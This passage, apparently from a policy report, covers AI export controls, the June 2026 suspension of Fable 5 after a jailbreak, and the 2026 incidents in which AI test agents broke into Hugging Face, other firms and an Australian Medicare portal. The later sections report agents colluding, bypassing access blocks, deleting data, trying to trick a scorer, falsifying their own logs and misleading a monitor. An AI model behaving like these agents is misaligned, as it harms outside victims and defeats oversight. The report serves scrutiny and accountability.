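His argument about access is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres that anyone can rent), and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Most governments cannot train a leading model, but they can adapt an open-weight one to their own languages and run it on local machines. Otherwise, they would have to send their citizens' data to foreign companies and accept those companies'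 terms.

Open weights can also make a regulator's work easier. Outside researchers can test a model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and can examine its internal workings as well as its answers. They can test the same version that a hospital uses. A bank that has validated an open model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change it without notice, although the bank has to install any security fixes itself. But publishing the weights does not disclose the training data, so outsiders still can't check what a model learned from.

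Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards unsupervised alternatives. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows how easily staff get round an employer's ban, but it is weak evidence about open weights because it concerned public AI tools in general. A ban on releasing a model for the first time is also different from a ban on using one that is already available.

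The disagreement seems to be mostly about what a particular release would add. If similar weights are already public, holding back another model prevents little harm and deprives users of some benefit. But if the model would be the first open one that could seriously help with, for example, a biological attack, releasing it could do very great harm, and nobody could recall the weights. Testing before release could show which case applies, and a developer could first offer the model only through its own service.

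DeepSeek and the Chinese government decide whether to release the weights of DeepSeek's models. Italy, South Korea and the United States all acted after the weights were public, when they could at most control how people within their own borders used them. A rule on release would need China's agreement or a way to limit what Chinese developers can train.

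## United States controls on chips and foreign access to models

The United States tries to limit the AI models Chinese developers can train by controlling their access to chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and production depends on a handful of firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. American law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can block a sale from Taiwan to China.

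The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on chips. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled chips to certain countries or to organisations on a restricted list, and BIS can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. BIS can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China.

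American rules on chip exports have shifted with the country's trade policy. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports country by country, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications. It required independent testing in the United States and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Because the cap is a share of American sales, it protects an American lead but sets no fixed limit on how much computing power Chinese developers can buy.

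### From the factory to the data centre

An export licence achieves little if the chips are then moved somewhere else. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors to many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Warning signs in a transaction oblige them to ask questions, so they can't avoid liability by choosing not to find out.

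Foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but arresting someone abroad requires extradition, and tracing the chips may require records held in another country. The United States therefore faces a milder version of the Portuguese inspector's problem in the WardNote example.

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The group allegedly shipped the real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who checked only the stickers would not have noticed the swap. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors were there.

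### Checking where a chip is and who uses it

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that could start within about a year. They support export controls, calling them "indispensable", but are open about how people could cheat. The table gives their effectiveness ratings for the main checks.

| Check | How it works | How someone might defeat it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare chips and serial numbers with export records | Replicas with copied labels | High |
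| Remote video | Auditors watch fixed cameras, or direct staff who carry one | A staged room or AI-generated video | Medium |
| Random return | The owner must quickly send in a particular chip | Moving its serial number to another chip | High |
| Signal delay | A trusted server times the chip's reply | Unusually fast connections, or control of the server | High |
| End-user check | The exporter examines who owns the customer | Shell companies, or resale after the check | Medium |
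| End-use check | The exporter compares the declared use with the customer's business | A real business with a second, undeclared use | Low |

Video is cheaper than sending inspectors, but someone could replace the live feed with a synthetic one. Auditors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can also film one another, so anyone who tampers with one appears in another's footage. Avellar and Grunewald still want video to supplement visits, because a camera covers only the room the company has declared.

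Under a system of random returns, BIS would pick a chip at random by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to, for example, the nearest American embassy. If a company had secretly moved 10% of its chips to China, 20 requests would have an 88% chance of naming at least one of them. If it had moved only 1%, the chance would fall to 18%, and BIS would need about 230 requests to reach 90%. The method is therefore much better at finding large diversions than small ones. The burden on owners seems tolerable, since operators already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, they replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be 45 chips a year in a data centre with 10,000.

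In end-user checks, the exporter searches corporate filings before export for hidden owners and links to restricted organisations. This can stop a sale to a front company, but it does not show what a buyer that seems legitimate will do with the chips later. End-use checks have a similar weakness. A property company ordering thousands of AI chips should attract questions, but a cloud company has an obvious reason to order them, whoever its customers are.

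### Locating a chip by signal delay

The signal-delay method relies on the limited speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so this reply would show that the chip is not there.

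A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so a chip that answers after 30 milliseconds could be 3,000 km away, far enough to be in Hong Kong, or in the next building on a congested network. A smuggler can make a chip's location uncertain by slowing its replies, but if the chip persistently fails to answer quickly, that would be a reason to send an inspector.

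A smuggler would need faster replies to make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and high-speed connections could mislead a check calibrated to ordinary internet traffic. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond reply could in principle come from 1,500 km away. That still excludes Hainan, but the margin is much smaller near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. The paper therefore recommends dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of smuggling.

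Advanced chips already hold a unique cryptographic key, so an ordinary computer in Singapore could not answer a location check for a smuggled chip. The paper estimates that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with Nvidia's profits. Nvidia is developing a system for these checks. The Chip Security Act, which would require them for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. But a chip can reply only after it is installed and connected, so the checks would not detect a theft from a warehouse.

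Someone must also act on the results of all these checks. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. They would give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors, though the accreditation system does not exist yet.

### What chip controls miss

A Chinese company can train AI models on chips it doesn't own by renting computing power from a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. The chips stay where the licence requires and pass every location check. American export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, which would at least reveal a customer renting enough for a large training run.

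Know-how is harder to control than chips. Developers publish training methods, and engineers change employers. If a better method halves the computation needed to train a model, a company can train twice as many models with the chips it already has. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek has done, others can use the model without training it themselves.

Distillation also reduces the need for chips, since a developer copying an American model this way needs mainly an account and many prompts. To prevent this through export policy, the US government would have to control access to the model itself. It tried to do so in June 2026, though its stated reason was not distillation.

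### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

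Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

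The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found in tests that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

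Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability that a Chinese model already offered them. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the ability was unique to Fable and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria.

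The government's worry had some basis. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company also expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of such abilities. But that would be a reason to restrict the model for everyone, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

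### Whether a prompt is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter restricted all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But this requires a "release" of the technology, and someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

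The Commerce Department could reply that enough of a model's answers allow someone to distil it. The essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules on foreigners inside the United States still exclude that version. Lawfare is more favorable to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

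A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether the government has this power. The government can use it several times before any judge rules on it. The order was effective despite this legal doubt. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic obeyed within hours while publicly disagreeing.

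R Street, an American think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That seems right for published weights but too strong for a hosted model, because the developer can switch it off. The developer could not separate foreigners from Americans, however, so it had to cut off both.

### The terms of restoration

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July.

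By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also stops harmless coding requests more often and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Foreign users therefore regained access to a slightly more restricted product, on terms that only the company and the American government had discussed.

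The company also promised to:

- give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them;
- quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide researchers and computing power for joint work on security;
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The technique in the Amazon report would score close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct. With an agreed scale, the government might not have issued the June order, or might at least have had to explain why it disagreed with the score.

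These promises resemble the voluntary review that Trump had ordered earlier in June, but developers now had a stronger reason to volunteer. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview before the model's wider release as "government-mandated". Whether the preview was requested or required may matter little to a company that has seen a rival's product go offline in an evening.

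### Customers and allied governments

The British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The practical damage was probably modest, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would be much more serious.

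If the Indian firm had built WardNote on Fable 5, the order would have covered the firm, because the American definition of a foreign national includes companies incorporated elsewhere. The Portuguese hospital would have lost its assistant late on a Friday night. Switching WardNote to another model might take an engineer an hour, but someone would have to check that the new version still caught dangerous drug combinations. Neither India nor Portugal would have had a say in the decision or an obvious way to appeal it.

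Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify (Bloomberg Law, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026).

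At that week's G7 summit, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. In *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Stargardter reports Macron's argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment. The scheme would make access more predictable for the trusted partners, but the United States would presumably still choose them.

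### Safety at the source or national advantage

The strongest point in Washington's favour is that it can act quickly. The Commerce Department took a model used around the world offline in one evening, while Ofcom's inquiry into Grok and the European Commission's first inquiry into model providers both ran for months without a decision. If a developer released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, people in every country would benefit from a government that could take it offline that quickly. The improved safeguards on Fable also protect people outside the United States.

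The order sorted people by citizenship, which is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. It covered a nurse in Lisbon but not an American hacker, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish foreign users from American ones. American organisations were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The H200 rule also looks more like trade policy than safety policy, since taking 25% of the revenue doesn't make a model trained on those chips less dangerous.

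Both readings fit the June order, and the Commerce Department could have made the first reading more convincing by publishing its evidence and its criteria for restoring access. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage for a while but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

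Reducing the EU's dependence on foreign technology will be slow. According to its own institutions, the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Nine days before the order, the Commission published proposals that aim to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Sergey Lagodinsky, the member of the European Parliament who worked on the nudification ban, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather build smaller and more efficient models than try to match the American ones.

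McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic in the EU?* that Austria asked the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic to the EU. This would probably be harder than it sounds. To run its existing models from Europe beyond US control, the company would have to move their weights there, and sending weights abroad fits the legal definition of an export much better than answering a prompt does. The new European data centres would also need advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the United States can refuse to license for export.

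## Test agents that broke into outside companies in 2026

Developers usually test how well a model can attack computer systems before they release it. The developer or a contractor sets up invented targets on a closed network, switches off safeguards that customers' versions have, and runs the model as an agent, a program that works through a long task on its own. In 2026, agents in several of these tests left their test environments and broke into real organisations. A ban on sales would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during the developers' own testing.

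### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator access to one cluster of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. In a July update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also entered four accounts on other online services.

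About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages that week, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards.

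Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unexpected activity in its research systems. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

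Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. They took the system offline and made some repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

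### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

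The tests used environments built by Irregular, a contractor with offices in Israel and the United States. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the invented target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used what it had collected to enter a security firm's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

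The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic would not name the victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the records, and staff found them only while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, covering much more than cybersecurity tests, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, and in each run one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

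### Developer, contractor, supplier and victim

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an unnamed organisation during an Irregular test, and blamed Irregular's set-up (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). In a separate case, OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test (quoted in Willison, 2026).

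A contractor that serves several developers can use what it learns from one client's accident to protect the others, but its mistakes can also affect all of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the public cases to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real domain, and the test environment had internet access. The company also says that clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

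Irregular did not say how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that an outside reader could not check anything in the company's account. He also pointed out that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. The UK AI Security Institute had named the models and counted the events when it reported unsanctioned actions in its own tests, so more detail was possible.

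Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, which put much of the blame on the test set-up. It later revised this view. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that its models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, and that they acted recklessly. It also regrets relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

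The new assessment increases the developer's share of the responsibility. Irregular controlled the network and the choice of name, while Anthropic had trained the model, switched off its safeguards and held records it could have checked sooner. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It has also set requirements that contractors must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

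In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran the tests itself, without a contractor. The test environment included software from a supplier, JFrog, and that software had flaws nobody had reported. JFrog can be expected to repair its product, but OpenAI hosted the software, decided what the agents could do with it, and knew by 5 July that they had misused it.

The victims had no part in these decisions. Irregular notes that the owner of the matching domain lacked several common security practices, which may explain why the attack succeeded, but the owner had never agreed to be a target. Hugging Face had the staff and tools to catch the intruders, but a small company might never have learned of the attack if the developer had not looked for it.

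The EU AI Act gives developers a reason to use firms like Irregular, because the Code of Practice normally calls for outside evaluators in testing. But the Act's duties on advanced models apply to the developer that sells the model, so the AI Office would have to deal with a careless contractor through the developers that hire it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

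Testing without internet access may underestimate what a model can do, because real attackers use the internet. Careful set-up does not remove the danger, however. In one of the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### The investigators and their powers

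Private and public investigators have examined these incidents, with very different rights to see the evidence.

| Investigator | What it can obtain | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | All their own records, and they choose what to publish | Reports between July and September |
| METR | The access that a developer agrees to give | A report on OpenAI; an agreement to investigate Anthropic |
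| US senators | Voluntary answers, unless a committee issues a subpoena | A letter to Meta; an inquiry into OpenAI |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony by legal demand | An industry-wide investigation |
| US states | Documents by legal demand, under their own laws | Several investigations, according to Virkkunen |
| Private litigants | Documents through a court, once they sue | In August, no word from Irregular or its clients of any planned claim |
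| European Commission | Information and access to models, under threat of fines | Replies under review; formal proceedings reportedly planned |

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more than any regulator has reported seeing. OpenAI did not pay METR, though METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates that the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed beyond what the report marks. The agreement did not cover the May incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, so METR could not judge how well the company had handled its first warnings.

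Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, includes records from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. Both arrangements still depend on the developer's consent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

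In Washington, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta questioning how it contains models and authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

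Computer-misuse and data-protection laws might also apply. A prosecutor would often have to show that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult when staff thought the network was closed. A victim suing for negligence would not need to prove intent, but would first have to know who attacked it.

### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence.

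In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) summarises a Euronews report from October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information. On 9 October Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

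In November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon why these questions were needed. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reported.

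The second problem she raises is harder to fix than the first. The Commission can punish a company that hides an incident, but a company cannot report something it has not noticed. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A reporting deadline of a few days would have made no difference, because the deadline normally runs from when the developer finds out.

The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. The site reports two requests to each company in total, so the request that Euronews described in October may be the one the Commission sent in August.

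On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. Its sources expected them as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could end in fines and would force the Commission to take a position on whether the AI Act covers a test.

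### The research exemption

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may come from the "development", sale or use of those models. The incidents happened during testing, which is part of development, so Article 55 seems to cover them even though Article 2(8) seems to exempt them.

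Lawyers whom Constantin mentions think the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Its wording supports them, because it excludes activity before release from the whole Act, including Article 55. On this reading, the word "development" would still have some use, because companies often keep training a model after its release. OpenAI's internal research model is the best example for this reading, because OpenAI did not plan to sell it and so may not count as its provider under the Act.

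There is also a practical argument for this reading. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and if the Commission fines it for what it found, the next developer may search less thoroughly. Developers might also choose easier tests and learn less about a model before selling it. METR admits that a similar concern, that its report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, influenced some of its editing decisions, though it stands by the conclusions.

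The Commission can reply that Article 55 already applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both sell advanced models in Europe. Most development work happens before a model's release. If the exemption covered all of that work, the duty to assess risks from development would cover only updates. The duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold also usually arises before release, so the drafters cannot have meant to exempt that whole period.

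Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and includes the provider's later work on it. A test agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore count as the same model that OpenAI sells, even with its safeguards switched off.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data, which implies that the trial is planned. This exception may therefore be of little use to the Commission in the Hugging Face case. Although the company's servers were real, an agent that leaves a closed test by accident fits the definition badly.

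The Commission seems to have a reasonable case if it challenges how the companies assessed the risks of models they were selling or about to sell. Its case would be weaker if it treated a break-in during a test as a breach in itself. Bloomberg's sources describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that officials prefer the first approach. The case is also stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, which went on sale, than for the two internal research models.

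A case would face two other difficulties. First, Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", and in November the Commission was still asking whether any European organisation had been affected. The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders that month had already asserted that AI systems had attacked European computers. A risk can exist without a European victim, but evidence of one would make the case easier to argue. Second, the duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce them, so it may need to show that the companies' failures continued after 2 August.

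If the courts accepted the companies' reading, a developer that kept its most capable model for internal research would not have to give the AI Office a risk assessment for it, even if the model attacked outsiders. Other laws would still apply to the attack, but they would mostly help after someone had been harmed. Data-protection authorities and prosecutors have no general duty to check how developers contain their models.

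### What the records could show afterwards

The investigations corrected the first accounts on several points. In July OpenAI thought that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might only guard the solutions better, while METR's explanation also gives it a reason to remove impossible tasks.

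METR also found that the agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. METR caught these, but an inspector who arrives afterward depends on records that the system under investigation may have been able to change.

The amount of material is another obstacle. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random without missing anything would have about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The inspector would need to read roughly 15,000 to have a 50% chance. Anthropic and METR therefore both used AI to search the records, though METR says the AI agents it relied on were often unreliable.

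Monitoring during a test could find a problem sooner, depending on what the monitor reads. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on records of the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation.

None of this could help the organisations that the agents had already entered or restore the records that Opus 4.7 deleted. It also came too late to affect how OpenAI trained its research model. During part of that training, agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, so the model may have learned some of this behaviour weeks before the attack. OpenAI stopped all use and training of the model on 25 July, a week before the Commission could have demanded access to it.

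The best remaining chance to prevent the break-in was probably between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal system and was deciding how to restart its tests. In its report, OpenAI mentions telling only one outsider in those days, JFrog, about the flaw in JFrog's software.

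## OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal

About three weeks before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, another of the company's agents broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had given it the harmless task of researching public spending on medicines. The agent ran on an experimental model that the company did not plan to release and that did not have all the safeguards of its public products. When a statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got past the restrictions and opened non-public files.

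The portal belongs to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Researchers use it to look up aggregate figures, and it holds no private or financial data about individuals, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The direct damage therefore seems to have been small. But Australia didn't learn of the break-in for nearly three months, and then only because OpenAI reported it.

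### The 84 days

Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November give the most detailed chronology. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to date the break-in to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search older records. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

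The usual figure for this delay is 84 days, as in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. That counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email; using one country's dates for both gives 83. Apparently nobody knew what the agent had done for the first 54 of those 83 days. Only OpenAI knew during the other 29, when the Australian parliament set up a committee on AI and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI later explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

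The email went to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff first saw it the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. In *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had planned to handle major AI incidents through existing crisis frameworks, but these could help only once someone recognised that the email reported a major incident. A call to a senior official would probably have avoided most of this delay.

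In New York on 24 September, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in. He complained about the delay and the choice of mailbox, and promised to examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion themselves, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### What the agent reached

OpenAI and the government agree that the agent read non-public files, retrieved aggregate statistics and wrote to an internal server. Neither has reported evidence that the agent opened patients' records.

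OpenAI's accounts conflict over whether the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In the email of 10 September, its security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. By the end of the month, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The later account is presumably more accurate. If so, Services Australia began its investigation with wrong information on an urgent point, since an intruder with working credentials may be able to come back.

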